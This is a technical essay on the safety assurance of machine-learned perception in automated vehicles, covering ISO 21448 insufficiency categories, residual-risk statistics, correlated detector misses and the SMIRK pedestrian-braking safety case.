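The labelling rule is wrong, so the failure to detect wheelchair users is a specification insufficiency. Whether it is also a performance insufficiency depends on whether we judge the capability of the trained network or the potential of the technology. The trained network cannot detect wheelchair users, but the same architecture might learn to do so from the same images with different labels. If only potential counted, many errors that better training data could fix would fall outside the performance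 category, perhaps including ISO's own example of the misread road sign. Judging the trained network is therefore better, and it puts the wheelchair case in both categories.

Testing may not reveal the mistake. If the annotators used the same rule for the test images, detecting a wheelchair user counts as a false detection and lowers the network's score, while missing one counts as correct.

### One network from camera to brake

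An end-to-end driving network turns camera images directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. It has no separate detector, so its developers may have no written requirement for perception. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, an analyst can compare its behaviour only with a requirement for the whole vehicle or with the recorded drives used to train the network.

The label for a collision with a pedestrian depends on what counts as the specification. If the specification is "do not hit pedestrians", the network has violated it, so the failure looks like a performance insufficiency. If the specification is a set of recorded drives and none of them shows a similar situation, the failure looks like a specification insufficiency. But "do not hit pedestrians" is too general to check, and recorded drives, like any other training set, can leave out situations the network will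 encounter.

*What's Really Different with AI?* partly avoids this problem by starting with the vehicle's behaviour. In its hypothetical example, a car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to brake in time. Analysts can identify this behaviour as hazardous without deciding whether the cause would be an electronic failure, a weak sensor, a weak network or a poor specification.

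In the same case, the gap changes form as the analysis continues. It first appears as the system's inability to predict correctly what occluded pedestrians will do. The analysis traces this inability to a specification that does not mention occluded areas, and proposes to correct it by requiring that the training data contain labelled examples of them.

Developers can specify how an end-to-end network must behave near an occluded area even if the network has no output for that area. Suppose a pedestrian could step out from behind parked vehicles 10 metres ahead. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car can stop in time only from about 32 km/h or less. Developers can require the car to pass the vehicles no faster than this, without referring to perception. If the car drives faster, it fails the requirement, but if it stays within the limit and still hits someone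 who appeared 6 metres ahead, the requirement was too weak.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the safety work behind BMW's first level 3 system, also leaves causes out of the initial hazard analysis. False braking could come from a programming error, a flipped bit in the hardware or a misclassification, and for most hazards of a level 3 system the engineers could not rule out any type of cause. Leaving causes out postpones the classification, but the developers still have to find the cause when they choose a repair.

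### New labels for an unchanged network

A developer can change a limitation's category by declaring it part of the ODD, which can include the system's own perception capabilities. The lower speed limit for the short-range sensor had this effect. Similarly, a developer whose detector cannot recognise wild boar could restrict the car to motorways with wildlife fences. The network would be unchanged, but its limitation would no longer contribute to a hazard on a fully fenced road.

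If a boar gets through a broken fence, the detector still misses it, but the problem may now lie in the specification, which treated fenced roads as free of animals. If a driver switches the function on where there is no fence, this counts as direct misuse under ISO 21448, even if the car could have detected its location and prevented this. The misuse can then be part of the triggering condition. The same weakness in the network has appeared as a performance insufficiency, as part of a specification insufficiency and as a problem exposed by misuse.

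A developer can also describe a limitation as intended behaviour, because ISO 21448's definition of the term allows for the inherent limits of components and technology. The relevant note adds a safeguard by referring to specified behaviour that does not represent an unreasonable risk. A warning in the manual that the system "may not detect wheelchair users" would not make the missed detections acceptable.

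Restricting a function can still be a real improvement. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, changing the product definition usually has the greatest effect on risk. In one of its examples, the developers drop automatic lane changes because the planned sensors would need an unrealistically low failure rate. The framework adds that a system meant to be safer than human drivers has to meet a stricter criterion if human drivers have fewer accidents under the restricted conditions.

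The label can also change with the level of analysis. Czarnecki and Kuwajima classify a detection range poorly chosen for the ODD as a specification insufficiency of the detector, while ISO lists a limited sensor range as a performance insufficiency. Both labels can be right for the same detector, because Czarnecki and Kuwajima's applies to the choice of range and ISO's to the range itself.

The wild boar case has the same structure. Suppose the manufacturer specifies that the car must stop for large animals, but the detector's specification lists only deer, cows and horses. An analyst assessing the whole vehicle may record a performance insufficiency because the car cannot do what its specification requires, while one assessing the detector records a specification insufficiency because it detects every animal on its list.

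### A bug in the labelling software

ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. The ISO 26262 definition of malfunctioning behaviour makes this interpretation tempting because, as Koopman and Widen quote it, it includes "unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent". No developer intends a car to miss a pedestrian, so a missed pedestrian could count as a malfunction.

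*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* comes close to this view, because it treats performance insufficiencies as expected deviations from safety requirements. It criticises ISO for using separate frameworks, which developers have to keep consistent. But it also explains why ISO 26262 alone is not enough. Under that standard, developers resolve every error they identify. If a system is required to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each to within 1 metre, intensive testing will always find violations, and developers cannot remove them all as they would remove programming errors.

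A bug in the labelling software is harder to place. Suppose the annotators draw correct boxes around wheelchair users, but the export program has a filter, meant to remove accidental boxes, that deletes any box not much taller than it is wide. Boxes around seated people often have this shape. The resulting training file can be the same as the one the bad labelling rule would have produced.

| Why wheelchair users have no boxes | What went wrong | Where the repair starts |
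|---|---|---|
| The labelling rule excludes them | The specification | Rewrite the rule, then label the images again |
| The annotators overlooked them | The annotation work | Correct the labels and check more of them |
| The export program deleted their boxes | The software tool | Fix the program and export the boxes again |

The bug is a systematic fault by any ordinary standard, because it is a programming mistake that recurs under the same circumstances. However, the faulty program never runs in the car. The car's software may execute the trained network perfectly, and a second computer with the same weights would miss the same people. A test of the finished car would therefore suggest a functional insufficiency.

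The best answer is to classify the tool and the network separately. The export program has a systematic fault, and the network that trained on its output has a functional insufficiency. The developers can then use the established methods for software tools, which ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover, and still measure how often the network misses people. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, engineers analyse the training and evaluation tools and take extra measures to keep tool errors from causing safety violations in the vehicle.

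The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 distinguishes output insufficiencies from systematic errors. The failure to detect the person on the road could still be either, depending on whether one looks at the network or at the bug that caused the failure.

Other vocabularies draw the boundary elsewhere. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) defines a fault as the root cause of a failure and includes problems with the quality of training data. Under that definition, all three rows of the table would describe faults. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that standards define "fault", "error" and "failure" inconsistently. In the definitions it adopts, an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, such as an annotator's mistake. In ISO/PAS 8800, an AI error occurs much later in the causal chain, at the AI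 element in the car.

### Proposals to repair or replace the split

#### Test data as the requirement

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) proposes using a specification of the test data as the requirement for a learned model, and making the specification or building of the training data part of the design. This avoids the problem of a program that memorises its training images, because the test uses other images.

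It also classifies errors clearly. If the test specification includes wild boar and the network misses them, the network has a performance insufficiency, whatever the training data contained. If the test specification omits them, the requirement is insufficient.

The proposal depends on someone writing a good test specification before looking at the available data. Developers usually divide one collection into training and test images, so an animal missing from one part is probably missing from the other. Practitioners also find data hard to specify. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), an interview study, reports difficulties including missing guidelines for selecting data, an unclear design domain and unsuitable safety standards. Developers often find out by experiment which training data they need. A specification they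 write afterwards may describe only what they happened to collect.

#### Partial specifications

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests that perception may be inherently unspecifiable, and that developers should therefore relax the demand for a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki develop this into partial specifications, which are formal constraints that every pair of input and output must satisfy. One useful type is an invariant:

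F(g(I)) = F(I) for every input I

The required function F should give the same result when its input undergoes a change g that should not matter. For example, a classifier that finds a pedestrian in an image should still find one after someone adds light snow. A developer can test this without defining "pedestrian". If the classifier fails the test, it has violated a written constraint, which points to a performance insufficiency.

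Burton's safety contracts extend the idea:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for every input i

Suppose a learned system's specification consists of assumptions about its surroundings and guarantees that the system must keep. If the assumptions hold and the system breaks a guarantee, its performance is insufficient. If it keeps every guarantee and the car is still dangerous, the guarantees are too weak. If the situation violates the assumptions, the developer has to examine the operational design domain (ODD) and how the car enforces it.

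Salay and Czarnecki themselves raise the main objection, which they call the grounding problem. A rule that defines a pedestrian by legs, arms and a torso needs definitions of those parts, which are no easier to specify in pixels than the pedestrian is. A wire-frame model of the body could help, but developers would still train it partly on examples. Invariants also have limits. Enough added snow will hide the pedestrian, so someone has to decide how much snow should make no difference.

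Developers can sometimes avoid the difficult category. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that distinguishing objects from empty space may be enough for avoiding obstacles, which conventional software might do alongside the learned detector. Such software could stop the car for a wild boar without recognising the animal, but it would not help the car predict where the boar will run.

#### Both labels

Since ISO's definitions can overlap, a developer could record both kinds of insufficiency for the same error. This requires no new theory, and it is accurate for the detector whose developers never listed wild boar. But a developer who regards the data as part of the specification could give both labels to nearly every error that comes from a data gap, and the classification would then provide little guidance.

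Recording a reason for each label reduces this problem. "Specification: the class list omits wild boar" and "performance: the detector missed 38 of 40 boar in the test" identify two pieces of work. A label should not be in the record if the developer cannot give a reason for it.

#### Root causes

Developers could also sort errors by root cause instead of by kind, using the classes in ISO/PAS 8800. They would then list the labelling rule, the annotators' oversight and the export bug separately, and could tell directly from each entry what to repair.

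But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) states that each cause it considers, from data to governance, will contribute to failures at more than one level of diagnosis. Weak change control, for example, could let a developer add an animal to the requirements without telling the people who collect images. It could also let a bug into the export program.

It is also unclear where the search for a root cause should stop. The training set may lack wild boar because the class list omits them, and the list may omit them because nobody studied forest roads, perhaps because the project was late. Each is a cause, and correcting each would prevent a different set of future errors.

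Root causes are the best guide to repairs when developers can find them. Partial specifications and separate test requirements are more useful earlier, because they give developers something to check before an error occurs. All of the proposals still require someone to anticipate cases such as wild boar.

### Whether a specification can be complete enough

Koopman and Widen make a more general criticism of ISO 21448. In their view, it allows for gaps in the requirements and relies on developers to find scenarios by repeated experiment, but is based on the assumption that developers can make the specification complete enough before deployment. That assumption may fail if hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, with many different hazards that are each very rare.

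Suppose a car handles 10,000 kinds of situation dangerously and meets each kind once every 100 million kilometres on average. Together they occur once every 10,000 kilometres. During 10 million kilometres of testing, the car would meet about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. Even if the developer corrected all of these perfectly, a dangerous situation would still occur about once every 11,000 kilometres.

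A defender of the standard can reply that ISO 21448 allows for incomplete specifications and unknown insufficiencies, and has separate clauses on evaluating unknown scenarios and on activities after release. The developer has to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, which may be possible even with some gaps in the specification.

Koopman and Widen accept that ISO 21448 supports improvement after release, but they object that it still presumes an acceptable level of risk at the first release. They prefer the approach of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, which allows for the expectation of acceptable risk being quite uncertain at first and requires developers to track safety indicators and use feedback from the road. The reply that ISO 21448 supports later improvement therefore answers the charge that it demands completeness, but not the doubt about how confident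 a developer can be at first release that the risk is acceptable.

The criticism also applies to conventional software, which can lack a rule for an unforeseen situation. *What's Really Different with AI?* argues that the open world causes much of the difficulty for any automated vehicle, however it is built. With a learned component, developers also cannot tell from inspecting the network what it will do in an unforeseen situation.

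### What depends on the label

The remedy depends on the label, even when the immediate work is the same. To correct the detector that misses wild boar, the developers will probably collect boar images and retrain it under either label. If the class list was incomplete, they also have to change the list, the dataset requirements and the tests. Otherwise the next detector, which may use a new camera and new images, could have the same weakness. If the list was complete but the boar images were not collected, they should find out why nobody noticed.

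The label can also affect who has to act. ISO 21448 has subclauses on distributed development and on elements that a company develops out of context, without a particular vehicle in mind. In a simple contract, the manufacturer is responsible for the requirements and the supplier for meeting them. This division works for a sensor that must reach 150 metres but reaches only 110.

Suppose instead that a manufacturer orders a detector that finds 95% of pedestrians, and the supplier writes the labelling rule that omits wheelchair users. The supplier can show that the detector met its target and call the omission a specification insufficiency in the order. The manufacturer can reply that "pedestrian" obviously includes people in wheelchairs, which would make it a performance insufficiency in the detector. The companies could avoid much of the dispute by agreeing in advance who defines the classes,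 who approves the labelling rule, which groups need separate targets and who must tell whom when the ODD changes.

Finally, the label determines which assurance deficit the developer records. An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge or evidence that lowers confidence in the safety claim. According to Burton, an essential part of assurance is an argument that the safety requirements are free from significant specification insufficiencies. For the animal detector, the corresponding deficit would be not knowing whether the list of animals is complete. Wildlife records, reviews by outside experts and reports from the road could reduce this deficit.

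For a performance insufficiency, the deficit might be not knowing how often the detector misses wild boar at night, which night tests could reduce. A developer who confuses the two deficits may collect the wrong evidence. For example, another 10,000 test images of deer, cows and horses would make the measured miss rate more precise but would provide no evidence that the list is complete. If the developer cannot tell from the records which deficit applies, they should enter both.

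## From known and unknown insufficiencies to a claim about residual risk

Before releasing a car, a developer has to argue that the risk left after all repairs is acceptable. Part of this residual risk comes from conditions the developer has found and measured, and part from conditions nobody has found.

### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, by whether the developer knows them and whether they are hazardous.

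| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2: rain at dusk, when tests show that the detector misses people | Area 1: a pedestrian in dry daylight, whom the car reliably detects |
| **Unknown** | Area 3: a type of clothing that defeats the detector and that nobody has tested | Area 4: an unusual vehicle that nobody has tested but that the car would handle well |

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes the work as moving hazards from area 3 to area 2 by identifying them, and from area 2 to area 1 by mitigating them. A scenario can also move back. For example, a late detection that was harmless may become dangerous if the developer raises the permitted speed.

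A known insufficiency can still have unknown triggering conditions. For example, a developer may know that a detector performs poorly at low contrast but not have considered a white van in front of a snowbank. That scenario is in area 3 until someone thinks of it or encounters it on the road.

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. If either risk is too high, they modify the system and repeat the evaluation.

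### Burton's contract and the distribution of inputs

Both kinds of evidence need a definition of success. Burton's safety contract, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)), requires the system's output M(i) to satisfy the guarantees G whenever the input i satisfies the assumptions A. For example, whenever an upright pedestrian is within 50 metres in daylight, the system must report a box in the right place. The contract does not apply in a snowstorm, so the developer needs another way to keep the car from driving in one.

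Nobody can check every input, and a learned component will fail on some. Burton therefore accepts a system if it keeps its guarantees often enough:

[ Σ P(i) over inputs where A(i) and G(i, M(i)) hold ] / [ Σ P(i) over inputs where A(i) holds ] ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of encountering input i in the ODD, so common inputs count for more than rare ones. AC is the lowest acceptable success rate.

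The result depends on P as well as on the detector. In the earlier example with 10,000 images, the detector found 98.75% of pedestrians, which would satisfy an AC of 98.5%. Only 1% of those images showed rain at dusk. In a city where rain at dusk makes up 5%, with correspondingly less dry daylight, the same detector would find 98.47% and fail to meet the AC.

Burton points out that nobody can characterise P perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving. Weather records show how often it rains at dusk, but not how often a pedestrian in a pale coat stands in front of a low sun. If the detector depends on a feature that nobody has listed, such as the pattern of the paving, nobody has counted how often that feature occurs. P also depends on where customers choose to drive, and it shifts as the streets change.

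In practice, developers divide the number of failures by the number of tested inputs. This gives every test input the same weight, so it approximates the true failure rate only if the test inputs resemble those on the road.

The inequality is stated per input, whereas an acceptance criterion is often stated per hour. A camera that delivers 20 frames per second produces 72,000 inputs an hour, so an AC of 99.99% per frame would allow about seven failures an hour.

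### The risk from a known condition

For a known condition, a developer can estimate the rate of hazardous events by multiplying three numbers. Suppose the condition is a pedestrian in front of a low sun:

- The car meets the condition 0.02 times per hour, or once every 50 hours.
- In each encounter, the detector has a 0.001 probability of missing the pedestrian for long enough to matter.
- If it does, there is a 0.1 probability that nothing downstream compensates, such as a radar or the tracking software.

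0.02 · 0.001 · 0.1 = 0.000002

The result is two hazardous events per million hours. Fifty such conditions would together cause one event every 10,000 hours, so the developer also has to add up the risks.

Testing requires much less driving when the developer knows the triggering condition. To show with 95% confidence that the miss probability is below 0.001, the developer needs 2,995 independent encounters without a miss. Collecting these in ordinary driving would take about 150,000 hours, but a team can stage them on a test track. If the developer did not know the condition, supporting the same overall rate would take 1.5 million hours of driving without an event.

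The uncertainties also add up when estimates are multiplied. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain how an annex of ISO 21448 multiplies the frequency of a triggering condition by the probability of hazardous behaviour when it occurs. If the developer establishes each number with 95% confidence, the confidence in the product is at least 90%. By the same reasoning, it is at least 85% for a product of three numbers.

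Each number must also apply to the triggering condition itself. A second camera may compensate for most misses on an ordinary day, but low sun can blind both cameras. Low winter sun may also coincide with the journey to school, in which case multiplying the average share of low-sun hours by the average number of pedestrians would underestimate exposure to pedestrians in low sun.

### A million hours without an event

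For unknown conditions, the developer has no separate factors to measure and can only drive and count. If hazardous events occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that the test does not exclude:

λ_max = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

If no event occurs in a million hours of driving, the event rate is at most about three per million hours, with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would take 1,000 days to drive that many hours.

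The limit also covers known conditions if the test includes them. A car with two events per million hours from known conditions alone would have a 14% chance of passing. If the developer instead excludes events with known causes from the count, the known rate has to be added to the limit, and the total could reach five per million hours.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Events occur independently, and their expected number grows in proportion to the hours driven.
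- The routes, seasons and traffic in the test resemble those of later use.
- The test team recognises every event, including those that happen when nobody is close enough to be hurt.
- The developer fixes the length of the test in advance.
- The learned model, the sensors and the rest of the software stay the same during the test and after release.

If an event occurs, the car fails the test. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the developer can't then drive for longer, because extending the test would raise the chance that an unsafe system passes. To tolerate one event and obtain the same limit, the developer has to plan for about 1.6 million hours of driving from the start.

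One possible shortcut is to count a more frequent event that precedes the hazardous one. For example, an emergency braking system first predicts a collision and then decides whether to brake. Suppose at most one false prediction in 100 leads to braking. Limiting false predictions to 300 per million hours would then limit false braking to three events per million hours, and about 10,000 hours without a false prediction would be enough to support the limit on false predictions.

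The figure of one in 100 is hard to establish because it requires 299 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. At 300 per million hours, collecting them takes almost a million hours, so the saving disappears. Researchers have proposed using recordings from earlier systems to supply the missing cases, but the developer must then show that the old recordings produce the same kinds of false prediction. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and concluded that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace it.

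According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), finding enough rare triggering conditions to justify high confidence may cost too much if there are very many of them, even when all the evidence about known hazards is favourable.

### Misses that persist from frame to frame

Developers sometimes try to derive the probability of a long miss from the miss rate per frame. If a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in each frame, independently of the other frames, the probability of three successive misses is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But a dark coat stays dark from one frame to the next. The same average of 5% can arise in very different ways:

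| How the 5% arises | Probability of three successive misses |
|---|---|
| Every frame has an independent 5% chance of a miss | 1 in 8,000 |
| For 10% of pedestrians, the detector misses 41% of frames; for the rest, it misses 1% | 1 in 145 |
| The detector misses 5% of pedestrians in every frame and always detects the rest | 1 in 20 |

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes the correlation to features of the object and its surroundings that persist over time. In simulated driving, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that a car could avoid a collision despite a low detection rate if each gap in detection was short enough.

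A system that votes over several images can still miss its safety target if the detector's misses are correlated. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for a camera that warns pilots of "no entry" signs at airports. The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of 12 images, and may fail for at most one sign in 5,000. If the detector has a 10% miss rate and misses are independent between images, the system fails for about one sign in 20,000. If the detector instead misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and always finds the others, the miss rate per image is still 10%, but the system fails for one sign in ten.

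Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. The calculation only sets the requirements, and Pai says developers must verify them on realistic, correlated sequences.

In a safety case, *The missing link* (2021) uses a separate formula for each condition to convert error rates per frame into rates of dangerous sequences. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker loses a stopped car after nine successive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and each had a 5% probability, fourteen in a row would practically never happen, but at ten frames per second, glare lasting a second and a half could cause all fourteen.

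### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for its learned component. The detector is from an older generation, but readers can check the argument because the requirements, data and results are public.

Borg and colleagues restricted the ODD to a country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, the detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it reports one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the object passes this check and a few plausibility rules.

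The developers trained the detector on three of the simulator's eight human figures and tested it on two others. A separate team then verified it on the remaining three (a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker), using 208,884 images. The table gives the main results with and without the second network.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
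| Correct detections in at least 93% of images within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Few sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues concluded that the complete component met every requirement, but they stated the limit for sequences inconsistently. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the results use a limit of 3%. The component had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it meets only the 3% limit.

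The misses also clustered. Without the second network, the detector missed 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If the misses had been independent, about three sequences would have contained two or more, but 201 did.

The verification team examined eight subsets: near, far, running, walking and partly visible pedestrians, men, women and children. The detector alone missed 16% of the people who were partly outside the image, a weakness that the average miss rate of 0.18% does not show. It missed 165 people in this subset, the same number as within 50 metres overall, so these are probably the same misses.

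In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, the system braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the two drives that ended in a collision, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres ahead. The system never braked for the cones, cubes and other simple shapes used as false obstacles.

At ten images per second, the verification data amount to less than six hours of video. More hours in the same simulator would reveal few unknown conditions, because it shows only what someone has added. *PCICF* (2025) later judged that the SMIRK data did not represent inner-city crossings well enough, because they show only single pedestrians, and it added groups of up to three.

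### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

SMIRK's second network is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. It was trained on pictures of pedestrians, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests an object unlike those in the training data. Such checks are called out-of-distribution detection, and they seem well suited to unknown conditions because nobody has to list the conditions first.

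In SMIRK, the check reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but increased misses from 210 to 2,972. About 92% of the additional misses, counted over all distances, were of the male road worker. The training figures wore ordinary or business clothes, so he probably looked unfamiliar. Once the system rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it and does not brake for it, so the check can cause persistent misses of unfamiliar pedestrians.

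The autoencoder also can't detect a pedestrian the detector missed, because it examines only objects the detector reported. Borg and colleagues first tried giving it the whole image. This showed promise for recognising nightfall or heavy fog, when a car could slow down or hand over control, but was not sensitive enough to reject the simple shapes.

Henriksson and colleagues compared three other methods on four image classifiers. To reject 95% of unfamiliar photographs from one collection, the methods also had to reject between 46% and 72% of familiar images. For random noise, that share ranged from under 1% to almost 100%, depending mainly on the classifier. The test images were small pictures of everyday objects and animals, but the results show that a method's success with one network is weak evidence that it will work with another.

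Later work considers the effect on the whole vehicle. In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) point out that the detector and the braking network share the same computer. Giving the detector more time can make it more accurate, but leaves less time for the network. Designing the two together reduced the estimated risk by 42.3% without using more computing resources. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies such monitoring to vision-based aircraft landing.

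A detector does not necessarily get an unfamiliar input wrong. It may recognise a person in an unusual hat and miss one in an ordinary dark coat. Burton therefore measures a run-time check by its diagnostic coverage, the share of a given class of errors that it catches. In the low-sun calculation, the 0.1 probability that nothing compensates corresponds to a coverage of 90%. Developers can measure coverage for known conditions, but for unknown ones they can only test with substitutes and hope these are similar enough.

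### Which gaps become assurance deficits

A known insufficiency with a well-measured rate belongs in the risk calculation, whereas a gap in the evidence for the safety claim is an assurance deficit. The claim can be false even if all the tests meet their validation targets. Burton describes the step from test results to actual performance as a "leap of faith" that developers should make as small as possible.

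The SMIRK results contain both kinds of gap, as well as an error in the requirements:

| Gap | How to record it |
|---|---|
| The detector misses 16% of partly visible people | A potential insufficiency, whose risk the developer must estimate or reduce |
| The verification data contain only three human figures | A deficit, because the results may not apply to other people |
| Every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature | A deficit, because real radar echoes vary |
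| The limit for sequences is 1% in one place and 3% in another | An error in the requirements, which the developer must correct before judging the result |
| The simulator contains only what someone added | A deficit, because the tests provide little evidence about area 3 |

The developer can't name an unknown insufficiency in such a record and can only state the limits of the search, for example that no test car drove in winter.

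A deficit is more serious when the claim relies more heavily on the missing evidence. If the figure of 0.02 encounters per hour comes from one region and could be three times higher elsewhere, the rate of hazardous events could rise from two to six per million hours. This would matter little if the acceptance criterion for that condition were ten per million hours, but it would undermine the claim if the criterion were five.

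### What retraining changes

Suppose the developer adds images with a low sun to the training data and retrains the detector. The car will still meet the condition about 0.02 times per hour, because this rate depends on the roads and the traffic, but the developer has to measure the miss probability again. The probability that nothing compensates may also change, because the new model may miss people at other distances or for longer.

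The million hours without an event are evidence about the old model. A developer who retrained monthly would need more than 3,000 test cars, each driving ten hours a day, to repeat the test for every version.

Retraining also means revisiting the list of triggering conditions. The old entries are still worth testing, although some may no longer cause misses. New triggering conditions can appear in scenarios that used to be in area 1. For example, a network that has learned to ignore reflections on wet roads might also start to ignore people in shiny raincoats.

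ISO 21448 allows developers to reduce the required driving "by using expert knowledge with similar systems", as Betschinske and colleagues quote it. They add that no established method exists for adjusting system-dependent probabilities from an earlier system. A developer can run both versions of the detector on the old recordings and inspect the frames where they disagree. This helps find new errors in recorded situations, but it does not show how the car would have driven with the new version, or what would happen in situations the old fleet never encountered.

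The figures can also become outdated even if the model is not retrained. Pai notes that a model's miss probability can change as its inputs drift, such as when a new type of scooter becomes popular. The developer therefore has to consider how long the inputs will remain similar enough for the measured probability to apply.
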